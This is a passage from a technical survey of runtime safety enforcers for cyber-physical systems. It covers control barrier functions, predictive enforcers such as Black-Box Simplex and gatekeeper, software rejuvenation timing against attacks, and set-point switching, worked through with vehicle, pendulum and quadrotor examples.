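With the vehicle at 6 metres and 4 m/s, μ(s) can contain every acceleration from −2 to 0 m/s². If the untrusted controller commands 1 m/s², the enforcer may send any of these values instead. All of them are safe for this period, but they leave the vehicle in different states. Coasting takes it to 4 metres at 4 m/s, where full braking is the only safe action left. Braking at 1 m/s² takes it to 4.125 metres at 3.5 m/s, about a metre more than it needs to stop. *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous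 Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019) therefore includes in the enforcer's definition a utility, which assigns a number to each safe action in each state and can be used to rank the replacements.

In the geo-fence example, the safe actions are headings. When the drone comes too close to one side of the fence, the enforcer selects a heading from a range that points away from that side. Near a corner, the heading has to point away from both sides.

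Andersson and colleagues write the sets as logical formulas and give them to an SMT solver while the drone flies. The solver first checks whether the proposed action satisfies the formulas. If it does not, a second query searches for values that do, and the enforcer uses those as the replacement. The requirement can be changed by editing a formula, without changing the enforcer's program. However, de Niz and colleagues could not establish a guaranteed upper limit on the solver's running time, so they needed a separate mechanism for late answers.

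A drone may have several enforcers, for example one for the fence and one for keeping a minimum distance from another drone. Andersson and colleagues rank them by priority. If the state is enforceable for all of them and they share a safe action, the combined enforcer passes the command or picks an action from the common set. If not, it drops the lowest-priority requirement and tries again.

In tests with two small drones, the separation enforcer pushed one drone away as the other approached. When the fence enforcer ranked higher, the pushed drone stopped at the fence and the other came too close, but when the separation enforcer ranked higher, the pushed drone crossed the fence. The ranking determines which requirement fails, and the induction proof holds only for the top-ranked enforcer. To protect both requirements, the designer has to compute one control-invariant set for the two together,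 which would make the enforcer act before a drone is trapped against the fence.

### Control barrier functions: the smallest correction

Nagumo's condition requires h' ≥ 0 only on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. An enforcer based on that condition alone would do nothing until the boundary and then intervene with full force. A control barrier function limits the fall of h everywhere in the set:

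h' = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and close to it only slowly. To see that the condition keeps the plant safe, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

(h e^(αt))' = (h' + αh) e^(αt) ≥ 0.

The condition ḣ ≥ −αh implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. If a disturbance has pushed the plant outside the set, the same condition makes h rise back towards zero, as long as some permitted input satisfies it there. More general versions replace αh with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.

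The function h qualifies as a control barrier function if every state in the set has a permitted input that satisfies the inequality. When the input enters the plant's equations linearly, h' = a(x) + b(x)u, and the inequality is linear in u. The enforcer can then find the smallest correction by solving

minimise (u − u₀)²

subject to a + bu + αh ≥ 0,  u in U.

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. With one input and no active actuator limit, its solution is a formula. Let η = a + bu₀ + αh. If η ≥ 0, the enforcer passes u₀. Otherwise it sends

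u = u₀ − η/b.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the corresponding formula for several inputs.

For the approaching vehicle, h = d − v²/4, a = −v and b = −v/2. The constraint becomes

u ≤ −2 + 2αh/v.

Suppose the vehicle is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the untrusted controller commands u₀ = 2, and α = 1 per second. Then h = 2 and η = −4 − 4 + 2 = −6, so the enforcer sends 2 − 3 = −1, which is half-strength braking. If the untrusted controller keeps commanding full acceleration, the vehicle brakes at between 1 and 1.6 m/s² for the next two seconds and then creeps up to the wall. It never accelerates, whereas it does under the switching enforcer with immediate hand-back.

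The table compares the highest acceleration (in m/s²) that passes at 4 m/s under this constraint and under the exact test for a period of 0.5 seconds.

| Distance to the wall | Exact test | Barrier, α = 2 | Barrier, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 7 m | 0.85 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 6 m | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 m | −0.94 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 4 m | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A smaller α makes the enforcer intervene earlier and more gently. The entry for 7 metres and α = 2 is too high, because the derivation assumes that the enforcer updates the command continuously. If the actuators hold an acceleration of 1 m/s² for half a second, the vehicle leaves the recoverable set. A smaller α reduces this error but does not always remove it. At 0.1 m/s and half a metre from the wall, even α = 1 permits full acceleration. After half a second of this, the vehicle has 0.2 metres left and needs 0.3 to stop.

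Wabersich and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the condition for whole periods:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s)h(current state),  0 < s ≤ 1.

With s = 1, the enforcer acts only when the next state would leave the set, as the exact test does. With s = 0.5, the vehicle at 6 metres must brake at 0.94 m/s² or more, so that at least half of its margin remains after the period. The condition still applies only to the state at the end of the period, so the states in between need their own check if the plant can leave the set and return within the period.

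#### A program with no solution

The quadratic program fails if no permitted input satisfies its constraint. This happens easily when a designer chooses h from the geometry alone. The distance d does not work for the vehicle, because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the input. A designer might then require one second of travel between the vehicle and the wall, h = d − v. With α = 1, the constraint is

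u ≤ d − 2v.

At 4 metres from the wall and 4 m/s, the program commands braking at 4 m/s², which is more than the vehicle can deliver, although full braking would still stop it at the wall. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the function h is positive, so the state counts as safe, but the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop.

According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty of the method is finding a valid function for nonlinear plants with input limits. Jäger and colleagues add that constraints can conflict even if each can be satisfied alone. Relaxing a constraint lets the solver return a command, but the guarantee no longer applies to that command.

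A dependable remedy is to build h from a region that an admissible backup law already keeps invariant. For a Lyapunov function, take h = c − V. The constraint becomes

V' ≤ α(c − V).

The backup law makes V' negative or zero throughout the region, so its command always satisfies the constraint, and the program always has a solution. When the pendulum is upright and moving at 0.3 radians per time unit, with c = 0.125, V is 0.045 and the constraint is 0.09 + 0.3u ≤ 0.08α. With α = 5, every torque satisfies the constraint, including those that increase V. On the boundary, the constraint allows only torques that do not increase V.

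Wabersich and colleagues obtain h from any bounded, convex control-invariant set that contains the equilibrium in its interior. They define h = 1 − γ, where γ(x) is the factor by which the set must be scaled for x to lie on its edge. For an ellipsoid V ≤ c with quadratic V, γ is √(V/c). Their proof covers only linear plants.

Unlike a Lyapunov function, a control barrier function does not require an equilibrium. Neither does a barrier certificate, which Yang and colleagues use to find the recoverable states under a fixed backup law. In one of their examples, a pump and a valve alternate, so the level in a water tank rises and falls for ever. A barrier certificate can still prove that the level stays within its limits.

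#### Sensor noise near the boundary

Under mild conditions, the corrected command changes continuously with the state, so in theory it does not jump as a Simplex enforcer's command does. But Jäger and colleagues list rapid switching among the faults of these filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary repeatedly activate and release the constraint. The vehicle's formula suggests that this effect can be much larger at low speed. With α = 1, a 10-centimetre error in the measured distance changes the limit on u by 0.05 m/s² at 4 m/s, but by 2 m/s² at 0.1 m/s. Wabersich and colleagues recommend smaller values of s for plants with noisy measurements or slow actuators, although the filter then intervenes earlier.

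### Places where the corrected plant gets stuck

A correction that keeps the plant safe can also stop it from ever reaching its target. Consider a drone in a horizontal plane whose velocity the controller sets directly. The target is at (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (2, 0). The untrusted controller steers straight for the target by commanding the velocity (−x, −y) at position (x, y). At (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, it commands (−3, 0). The quadratic program removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which here is all of it, so the drone stops there permanently. The enforcer has created an equilibrium that does not exist when the untrusted controller runs alone.

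With this controller, the new equilibrium is unstable. A drone slightly to one side of the axis retains a small sideways velocity, which carries it around the obstacle. But suppose the controller commands (−k₁x, −k₂y). At a small angle φ from the axis, measured around the obstacle's centre, the drone's angle changes at the rate

φ' ≈ (3k₁ − k₂)φ.

If k₂ is more than three times k₁, the drone returns to the axis, and any drone that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. Without the obstacle, the same controller would bring the drone to the target from any starting point.

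Chen and colleagues use training to remove such stable traps. They adjust the controller's gains, α and the weights in the quadratic program together, using simulated trajectories from 512 random starting positions at a time. The objective penalises trajectories that stay far from the target. Every training step must satisfy a Lyapunov inequality, which ensures that the controller remains stable without the enforcer, even if training ends early.

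In their example with one round obstacle, the initial controller had a stable trap on the obstacle's edge. After training, all the simulated trajectories reached the target and suggested that only one unstable equilibrium remained. With five elliptical obstacles, they observed three stable traps before training and none afterwards, though unstable equilibria remained. For linear controllers with such a filter, one unstable equilibrium is the best possible result around an obstacle. The drone passes to the left of the obstacle from some starting positions and to the right from others, and a continuous control law has to leave at least one position in between from which it passes on neither side.

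This evidence is limited to planar examples in which the controller sets the velocity and the actuators have no limits, and the absence of traps was inferred only from sampled trajectories. The method also requires the designer to be able to retrain the controller. It can improve a well-meant controller, but a hostile one can still hold the plant in place at any time, because standing still is usually safe.

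### Predictive enforcers: a checked plan in store

All the designs so far need a set of recoverable states in advance. A predictive enforcer instead stores a plan, which is a list of commands that take the plant from its current state to one where it can remain safely, such as a parked car or a landed drone. In each period, a planner proposes a new plan that starts with the untrusted controller's command, and the enforcer simulates it. If the whole plan is safe, the enforcer stores it in place of the old one and sends its first command. Otherwise, the enforcer sends the next command of the old plan.

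For example, the vehicle is 8.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s when the untrusted controller commands full acceleration. The new plan is to accelerate for one period and then brake for five. This would stop the vehicle exactly at the wall, so the enforcer accepts the plan. Half a second later the vehicle is 6.25 metres away at 5 m/s, and the untrusted controller again commands full acceleration. Another period of acceleration would leave the vehicle 3.5 metres from the wall at 6 m/s, and it would need 9 metres to stop. The enforcer therefore rejects the new plan and continues with the stored braking.

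In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that the enforcer keeps the plant safe even if the planner is as unreliable as the untrusted controller. They call a plan permanently safe if the plant stays in the allowed set while it executes the plan and then repeats the last command forever, under every possible disturbance. The plant starts with such a plan. In each period, the enforcer either replaces the plan with another permanently safe one or applies its first command and keeps the rest, which is still permanently safe. If the planner crashes or the simulation takes too long, the enforcer can still use the stored plan.

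An enforcer could guarantee safety by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a transparency theorem. They show that the untrusted controller's commands always reach the plant if every command leaves the plant with some permanently safe plan, the planner always finds such a plan when one exists, and the enforcer accepts every such plan. Real planners miss some of these plans, and the enforcer then intervenes unnecessarily.

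A list of fixed commands does not suit every plant. No fixed torque sequence can balance the pendulum indefinitely, because even the smallest disturbance grows. Instead, the plan only needs to bring the pendulum into a proven sublevel set of the Lyapunov function, where the backup law takes over. The plan may start far outside this set, whereas using the backup law alone would confine the pendulum to it. Because the set is invariant, the enforcer can guarantee safety for all time by simulating only a limited time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) also proves this for its own plans.

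#### Choosing when to switch

Some planners always switch to the backup law after one period, as in model predictive shielding, one of the three designs that Kim and colleagues compare. This rule can reject a command even when continuing would be safe. For example, a car already on a railway crossing cannot safely brake at once, but it can drive off the tracks and then brake.

The gatekeeper algorithm tries several switching times, starting with the longest, and accepts the first plan that is safe. One of these times is a single period, so gatekeeper accepts every command that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more. A third design, the backup control barrier function, uses the simulated backup trajectory to define h and then solves a quadratic program. Gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged wherever this program does, except possibly at the edges of the region where the program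 makes no correction.

Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through, and the robot could shelter in a side pocket. With gatekeeper, the original controller was in control 87.5 per cent of the time and the robot reached its goal. The original controller was in control 55.3 per cent of the time with model predictive shielding and 28.8 per cent with the backup barrier function, and in both cases the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Testing many switching times one after another took 10.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.3 for a single one, but testing them in parallel also took 1.3.

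The advantage depends on correctly forecasting the untrusted controller's commands. In these simulations the controller was a known feedback law, so the enforcer could calculate its future commands. A hostile controller can appear safe in the forecast and then issue different commands. If the enforcer has accepted a plan that becomes safe only after three seconds, switching to the backup law after one second may itself cause an accident.

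The enforcer can keep the guarantee by executing the accepted plan itself. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of gatekeeper in which the mission planner submits a trajectory, the robot commits to it once it passes the check, and only another valid trajectory can replace it. The paper applies the same scheme to batteries by requiring each plan to end at a charging station before the energy runs out. Black-Box Simplex doesn't need to predict what the untrusted controller will do, because each plan contains only one command from that controller, and that command has already arrived.

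## How long an untrusted controller can be left alone

Some enforcers let the untrusted controller run the machine for a fixed time T without checking individual commands, then switch to the backup controller whatever the machine is doing. This is safe if no sequence of permitted commands lasting T can take the machine out of the region from which the backup controller can recover it.

Suppose the vehicle is stationary 8 metres from the wall when the untrusted controller takes over. The worst command is full acceleration towards the wall. After T seconds the vehicle has covered T² metres and is moving at 2T m/s, so it needs another T² metres to stop. It stops in time if 2T² ≤ 8, so the untrusted controller can run for at most two seconds. If the enforcer caps untrusted accelerations at 0.5 m/s² but lets the backup controller brake at full strength, this limit rises to about five seconds.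 Recovery can take longer than the attack. After two seconds of full acceleration, the backup controller needs six seconds to bring the vehicle to rest where it started.

### Reloading the software from a clean copy

Timers of this kind are mainly a defence against attackers who can alter a controller's program while it runs. Such an attacker may also be able to disable the software meant to detect the attack. Software rejuvenation regularly replaces the running program with a clean copy, so it does not need to detect the attack. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work from 1995 on software ageing, meaning failures that occur when a running program reaches a state its designers did not anticipate. Designers can use the average time between such failures to decide how often to reload, but to protect against an attack,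 the reload has to come before the attacker can do irreversible damage.

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, point out that physical machines have inertia, so even an attacker with complete control of the software needs time to make the plant unsafe. The design by Romagnoli and colleagues uses that time in a cycle with three phases:

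1. **Mission control.** The untrusted controller runs the plant and communicates over a network, through which attacks can arrive.
2. **Software refresh.** A timer expires, and protected code cuts the network connection and reloads the software.
3. **Safety control.** The backup controller runs, still disconnected, until the plant is close enough to its equilibrium. The protected code then restarts the timer and reconnects the network.

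During the refresh, the actuators hold the last command, which an attacker may have chosen. T therefore has to cover both mission control and the refresh, so the timer must expire one refresh time before T ends. *CIPS* (2026) proves a general result that this timing is also the best: if the system is deterministic and the benefit grows in proportion to the time between renewals, each renewal should start exactly one renewal time before the earliest possible failure.

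The timing argument also applies to a controller that is merely unreliable. Reloading a faulty neural network restores the same faults, but the backup controller still takes over in time.

### Three conditions on two neighbourhoods

The plant must never leave the outer neighbourhood, V ≤ c, and must be inside the inner one, V ≤ εc, before the untrusted controller takes over. Romagnoli and colleagues show that the plant stays in the outer neighbourhood for ever if

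- it starts there,
- the backup law brings it from every state in the outer neighbourhood to the inner one within a bounded time, and
- for some time T longer than the reload, no permitted input can drive it from the inner neighbourhood out of the outer one.

The backup controller first brings the plant to the inner neighbourhood. The untrusted controller then runs, and by the third condition the plant is still in the outer neighbourhood when the reload ends. The backup controller can therefore return it to the inner neighbourhood, and the same argument covers every later cycle. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except the limits on its inputs.

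As stated, the second condition requires only that the plant reach the inner neighbourhood, so the plant could leave the outer one on the way. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* rules this out by requiring both neighbourhoods to be positively invariant under the backup law. Sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function meet this requirement automatically.

In conference slides from 2019, Romagnoli and colleagues extend both timing results to nonlinear plants. The return time is again finite, and escape always takes some positive time because an attacker can move the plant only at a limited speed. However, the escape time may be shorter than the reload time, and then the design fails.

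### The pendulum's escape time

This example uses the pendulum's function V = θ² + ½(θ + ω)², with an outer level of 0.125 and an inner level of 0.0125. The enforcer limits the untrusted controller to a torque of at most m, in the pendulum's units, where the motor's maximum torque is 1.

To bound the escape time, write q = (θ + ω)/√2, so that V = θ² + q². The torque contributes (θ + ω)u to V', which is at most m√(2V). The rest of V' is

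−2θ² + √2(1 + κ)θq + 2q², with κ = (sin θ)/θ.

Since κ is never greater than 1, this expression never exceeds √6·V. Together,

V' ≤ √6·V + m√(2V).

Dividing by 2√V gives a simpler inequality for √V, which acts as a measure of distance from the equilibrium:

(√V)' ≤ 1.225√V + 0.707m.

The first term comes from the pendulum's tendency to fall and the second from the torque. If √V grew as fast as this inequality allows, it would take the time

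T = (1/1.225) · ln[(1.225√c + 0.707m) / (1.225√(εc) + 0.707m)]

to go from the inner boundary to the outer one. No torque signal within the cap can do it faster, however it varies.

With m = 1, escape takes at least about 0.24 time units. Halving the permitted torque raises this minimum to about 0.39. The bound is close to exact. If the pendulum is almost upright and moving at 0.14 radians per time unit, full torque in the direction of motion drives it out after about 0.25 time units.

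Returning takes much longer. The bound ln(1/ε)/γ, with γ ≈ 0.586, is at most about 3.9 time units, and solving the linearised equations exactly gives a worst case of about 2.5. The table converts the bounds to real time for a pendulum one metre long.

| Inner level as a share of the outer | Escape time, full torque | Escape time, half torque | Return time at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54 ms | 83 ms | 0.76 s |
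| 10% | 78 ms | 123 ms | 1.26 s |
| 1% | 109 ms | 178 ms | 2.51 s |

A reload that takes 100 milliseconds would rule out the first row entirely. At an inner level of 10 per cent, the reload would be feasible only with the torque cap, and the untrusted controller would then have 23 milliseconds per cycle.

Shrinking the inner neighbourhood has a limited effect. Even if the pendulum starts exactly upright and at rest, full torque can drive it out in about 0.4 time units, or 127 milliseconds. The return bound also keeps growing as ε falls. Capping the torque is often better, and it need not hinder a well-behaved controller. Within the 10 per cent neighbourhood, the balancing law never uses more than 0.32 units of torque, so a cap of 0.5 doesn't affect it there.

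How much of the time the untrusted controller is in control also depends on attacks. If it keeps the pendulum in the inner neighbourhood, it loses only the reload time, because the backup controller does not need to recover the pendulum. Under constant attack with full torque, recovery could take so much of each cycle that the untrusted controller would control the pendulum only about 6 per cent of the time.

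### A hovering quadrotor

Romagnoli and colleagues apply the three conditions to a simulated quadrotor that hovers at one point. Besides the limits on position and angle described earlier, its velocity must stay below 2 m/s in each horizontal direction and 5 m/s vertically, and its rotation rates below 5 radians per second. With an inner level of 0.01, they find T = 0.37 seconds. The reload takes 0.1 seconds of this, so the untrusted controller can run for 0.27 seconds at a time.

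To reach even this figure, they cap the untrusted controller's roll and pitch torques at ±0.0033 N·m. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* gives ±0.66 N·m as the torque available for the same type of drone, so the cap is 0.5 per cent of it. The yaw cap of ±0.0005 N·m is the same fraction of the available ±0.1 N·m. These caps do not apply to the backup controller.

The caps apply to the untrusted controller whether or not anyone has attacked it. Under constant torque, the angle a drone turns from rest is proportional to the torque and to the square of the time, so with 0.5 per cent of the torque, tilting to any given angle takes about 14 times as long. The drone can still make gentle corrections while it hovers, but it loses most of its ability to turn quickly or resist a strong gust. Romagnoli and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits improve security but reduce performance.

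They calculate T from the linearised equations, using a method that overestimates how far an attacker can push the state. They enclose the inner ellipsoid in a polytope and move each face outwards as far as the worst permitted input could push the state in that direction. For a linear plant, the worst input at each moment is one of the extreme commands, so they only need to compare those. T is the longest time for which every corner of the resulting polytope still lies in the outer ellipsoid.

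Starting from a polytope makes the answer conservative. If the inner ellipsoid were a 12-dimensional ball and the polytope were the smallest box around it, V at the corners of the box would be 12 times its value on the ball's surface. Any inner level above about 0.083 (1/12) would then fail the test before the attacker acted.

This caution covers only the linear model, whereas the simulation used the nonlinear equations. The two should differ only modestly at first, since the inner neighbourhood permits a tilt of at most 4.5 degrees, but the calculation does not bound the difference.

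In Romagnoli and colleagues' simulated attacks, the drone never reached the boundary of the outer neighbourhood. One attack switched off all the propellers, and another tried to steer the drone to a different equilibrium. The result for the propeller attack is plausible because a drone that starts at rest and falls freely for 0.37 seconds drops 0.67 metres and reaches 3.6 m/s, which is within the vertical limits. But a few attacks can't show that every permitted input is harmless.

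*Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* uses a larger inner level, 0.05, with tighter limits on position. It assumes that an attacker can command any total thrust between 2 and 14 newtons, and hovering takes about 7.8. T is then 0.18 seconds, which is workable because the reload takes 0.03 seconds.

In *A Linear Programming Approach to Computing Safe Sets for Software Rejuvenation*, Arauz, Maestre and colleagues (2022) use linear programming to compute both a safe set and the time between reloads for discrete-time plants. They try the method on a simulated microgrid.

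### Timing found by experiment

The theory so far assumes that the backup controller knows the state as soon as the reload ends. On a real drone, an estimator infers the state from noisy sensor readings. A reload resets the estimator to an old estimate, although the drone has moved in the meantime.

*Runtime System Support for CPS Software Rejuvenation* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. Its system saves a new clean copy in every cycle, after the backup controller has recovered the drone and before the network reconnects, instead of keeping one from the start of the flight. Restoring a copy takes about 15 milliseconds, and saving one takes about 20. The backup controller must also run for a minimum time before the estimate is reliable enough for the enforcer to hand over control.

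A second article from the same year, *Software Rejuvenation for Safe Operation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives an empirical way to choose these times. The researchers ran the actual autopilot software against a simulated drone. For each combination of mission-control time and estimator wait, they attacked the drone 45 times in a row, each time trying to push it out of the safe region as fast as possible, and recorded the highest value of V. Shorter mission control and longer waits both made the drone safer, and the most robust settings were near 0.2 seconds of mission control and 3 seconds of waiting.

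With 0.3 seconds of mission control and the same three-second wait, the drone flew around a one-metre square and recovered from the attacks. The untrusted controller therefore had control for at most about 9 per cent of the time. This limit applies even without an attack, because the estimator needs this wait after every reload. In attack-free flights, the drone took longer and followed its path less accurately than without rejuvenation.

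The attacks were designed to do as much damage as possible, so the results are stronger evidence than random tests would give, but the results don't prove that the chosen times are safe in every state. Romagnoli and colleagues suggest reloading only when a detector flags a possible attack, which would require a detector that the attacker cannot tamper with.

*REPOSE* (2026) checks whether the control loop can tolerate the delay from a security operation, such as a clean-up or a restart, before scheduling it. An enforcer that relies on the escape time has less scheduling freedom, because postponing a reload past its deadline removes the guarantee.

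### Persistent attacks

An attacker who returns after every reload can't make the plant leave the outer neighbourhood, but can stop it from doing anything useful. Romagnoli, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Software Rejuvenation Under Persistent Attacks in Constrained Environments* with a drone meant to fly through a series of points. They used an inner level of 0.01, a T of 0.12 seconds and a reload time of 0.05 seconds. Ten seconds into the run, the attacker began trying to crash the drone. The drone stayed in its safe set, but it also stayed near the same point, because the enforcer moves the target only when the drone is close to the current one.

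Their remedy is a recovery mode that connects the network for only 0.05 seconds at a time. They assume that a new attack needs at least that long to take effect after a reload, so the drone can receive a new target and briefly fly under working software. In the simulation, this mode started after about 22 seconds and brought the drone down to 6 centimetres above the ground. From there, the backup controller could land it without a connection. The three conditions above do not depend on how quickly an attacker works, but the recovery mode could fail if an attack took effect in less than 0.05 seconds.

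### Setting the timer from the current state

A fixed T has to be short enough to be safe even when the plant starts in the worst state in the inner neighbourhood. Abdi and colleagues instead use the plant's current state to calculate a new restart time after every reboot. For the pendulum with full torque, starting exactly upright and at rest would raise the guaranteed time from 0.24 to 0.39 time units.

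Their program looks for a restart time that meets three requirements. The plant must stay within its limits until the next reboot is complete, even if an attacker has full control. It must then stay within them while the backup controller runs for a set time, and it must be in the recoverable region when that time ends. If no restart time qualifies, the backup controller keeps control for another interval and the program searches again.

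The calculation has to run while the machine operates, whereas the design with a fixed T does all of it beforehand. In both designs, frequent restarts affect fast, unstable machines the most. Abdi and colleagues expect a negligible effect on a warehouse's temperature control and a larger one on aircraft.

### Comparing other ways to recover

Periodic reloading is one of several ways to limit how long an attacker keeps control. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares them by how long each leaves the plant under corrupted or missing control. In BFT++, several differently built copies of the controller run side by side, and an attack that works on one copy makes another crash. The crash triggers a restoration from backup. In the worst case, the attacker has control for two control periods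 and the restoration takes two more, so the plant stays safe if it can tolerate four periods of corrupted or missing control.

Periodic restarts also stop attacks that cause no crash, but the attacker may control the system for the whole time between restarts. Two identical controllers can take turns restarting, so that one is always working. According to Al Maruf and colleagues, using two controllers is worthwhile only if a restart takes relatively long.

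A large system may have many controllers, and attackers can compromise them in any order or all at once. For such systems, Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, derive a simple condition. Let M be the safety margin before the attack, Tᵢ the recovery time of controller i, and ρᵢ the fastest rate at which that controller's false commands can use up the margin. The system stays safe if

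ρ₁T₁ + ρ₂T₂ + … + ρₙTₙ ≤ M,

provided that the normal control laws would not reduce the margin themselves. The order and overlap of the attacks do not matter, because each controller can use up at most ρᵢTᵢ in total. Controllers with a large ρᵢ should therefore get the fastest recovery.

This simpler condition permits less time because it applies the worst rate everywhere, although that rate occurs only at the outer boundary. For the pendulum, the margin is 0.125 − 0.0125 = 0.1125 and the worst rate is 1, so the condition allows only 0.11 time units, less than half the time guaranteed by the growth of √V. Badr and Al Maruf recover some of the lost time by dividing the margin into slices, each with its own rate. With very thin slices, the permitted time for the pendulum rises to about 0.21.

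For repeated attacks, they also assume that every gap between rounds is long enough for the system to regain its margin. Software rejuvenation does not need this assumption, because it keeps the network disconnected until the plant is back in the inner neighbourhood.

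## Moving from one equilibrium to the next

An outer neighbourhood keeps a machine near one equilibrium. For the quadrotor in *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control*, it extends at most 1 metre from the hovering point in each horizontal direction, so the drone could not cross a large room. To let the drone travel farther, the designer divides the mission into a sequence of equilibria, or set points. In de Niz's slides, each set point has its own safe set. In open air these sets are copies of one another, because the drone's equations of motion do not depend on its position. The designer can compute V once and recentre it on each set point.

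### When to switch and how far to move

The enforcer adopts the next set point only when the current state lies in the region around it. Until then the old backup law keeps the plant in the old region, and afterwards the new law keeps it in the new one. This guarantee doesn't hold for a set point that is too far away. A linear law tilts a drone roughly in proportion to its distance from the set point, so if that distance is large, the law could tilt the drone too far for its propellers to hold it up.

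If an untrusted controller runs between checks, the rule is stricter. The state must lie in the inner neighbourhood of the next equilibrium, because the guaranteed escape time is measured from there.

*Path Planning using Positive Invariant Sets* (2017) finds routes that need not be straight lines. It arranges local controllers in a graph, each with an ellipsoid around its own equilibrium. A search finds a sequence of controllers from the initial state to the target, and control switches to the next controller when the plant's state enters that controller's ellipsoid.

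Suppose the controller of a drone in a corridor sets its velocity directly, so x' = u, with a top speed of 1 m/s. The backup law for the set point r is u = −(x − r), with Lyapunov function V = (x − r)², and the drone must stay within 1 metre of r. If the untrusted controller can act for half a second, it can move the drone half a metre, so the drone must start within 0.5 metres of r. The enforcer changes the set point only when the drone is within 0.1 metres of the current one, so consecutive set points can be up to 0.4 metres apart.

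After a step of s metres, the drone is at most 0.1 + s metres from the new set point. This distance must not exceed 0.5, so the largest permitted step is 0.4 metres. With a step of 0.5 metres, the drone could start 0.6 metres from the new set point, and an attack could carry it to 1.1.

In terms of V, the outer level is 1, the inner level is ε = 0.25 and the switching level is ε_w = 0.01. The largest step is

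√ε − √ε_w.

The same formula holds for a quadratic V = xᵀPx with several state variables, if the length of a step Δ is measured as √(ΔᵀPΔ).

Smaller steps can make the journey faster. Under the backup law, the drone takes 1.6 seconds to get from 0.5 metres to 0.1 metres from its set point, an average of 0.25 m/s. If it can switch to the next set point when it is still 0.4 metres away, each step shrinks to 0.1 metres but takes only 0.22 seconds, and the average speed rises to 0.45 m/s. Software rejuvenation removes this advantage because the set point can change only once per reload cycle. With a two-second cycle, steps of 0.1 metres would give a speed of 0.05 m/s.

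In *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation for Safe and Efficient UAV Navigation*, Chen, Mitsopoulos and Romagnoli (2023) trained a neural network to choose the step length within the limit above. Each cycle of their simulated drone took at least 1.91 seconds, mostly to let the state estimate recover after a reload. A flight of 6.9 metres took 116 seconds with a fixed rule for the step length and 106 seconds with the network. The gain is small and comes from one route without attacks, but the design shows how an enforcer can use an unverified network to save time while keeping its steps within the safe limit.

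### A quadrotor that follows a path

The 2018 tracking design by Romagnoli and colleagues adds a third ellipsoid (V ≤ 0.01) inside the existing outer (V ≤ 1) and inner (V ≤ 0.05) ellipsoids. The drone must reach this smallest ellipsoid before the set point changes.

The simulated drone can tolerate 0.18 seconds of uncertain control. The reload takes 0.03 seconds of that, which leaves the untrusted tracking controller at most 0.15 seconds per cycle. If the drone reaches the smallest ellipsoid, the controller stops early and the software reloads. The next set point takes effect after the reload, once the drone is in the inner ellipsoid.

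New set points can arrive over the same network as an attack, so protected code authenticates each one and keeps the current set point if the check fails. Authentication confirms where a set point came from, but not that the drone can move to it safely from its current state. The 2018 design specifies when to switch but gives no limit on the distance between set points.

With levels of 0.05 and 0.01, the step formula gives 0.124. The outer ellipsoid extends at most 1 metre horizontally, so no step can exceed about 12 centimetres in that direction. The simulated mission moved the drone 2 metres sideways and 2 metres up, which would take at least 17 steps if each step had to be safe from anywhere in the smallest ellipsoid.

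In *Software Rejuvenation Under Persistent Attacks in Constrained Environments*, Romagnoli and colleagues add a direct check. The drone accepts a set point only if its current state lies in the new inner ellipsoid and that ellipsoid is clear of obstacles. An attacker who can forge set points could still lead the drone anywhere through a series of acceptable steps, so its owner could lose it even though it would not crash. The paper leaves attacks on the communication channel as an open problem.

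In the 2018 simulation, an attack switched off the propellers during the climb. The drone's vertical speed took it out of the inner ellipsoid while its position was still within the limits. After the reload, the backup controller therefore kept control until the speed had also recovered. The set point did not move until the drone had returned to the smallest ellipsoid, and then the climb continued. The simulation tested only one attack, so it illustrates the switching rule but provides little evidence of how much margin the design has.

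### Safety without progress

A mission also requires liveness, which means the plant must eventually reach every set point. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2019) prove safety and liveness separately in *Safety and liveness of software rejuvenation for secure tracking control*.

The safety proof allows for attacks and requires each switching ellipsoid to lie inside the next inner ellipsoid. The liveness proof assumes no attacks. Its main condition, given in Romagnoli and colleagues' 2019 slides, is that a full cycle starting from any state inside the inner ellipsoid but outside the switching one must reduce V by at least a fixed amount δ. If the inner ellipsoid's level is 0.05, the switching ellipsoid's level is 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the drone can switch after at most eight cycles.

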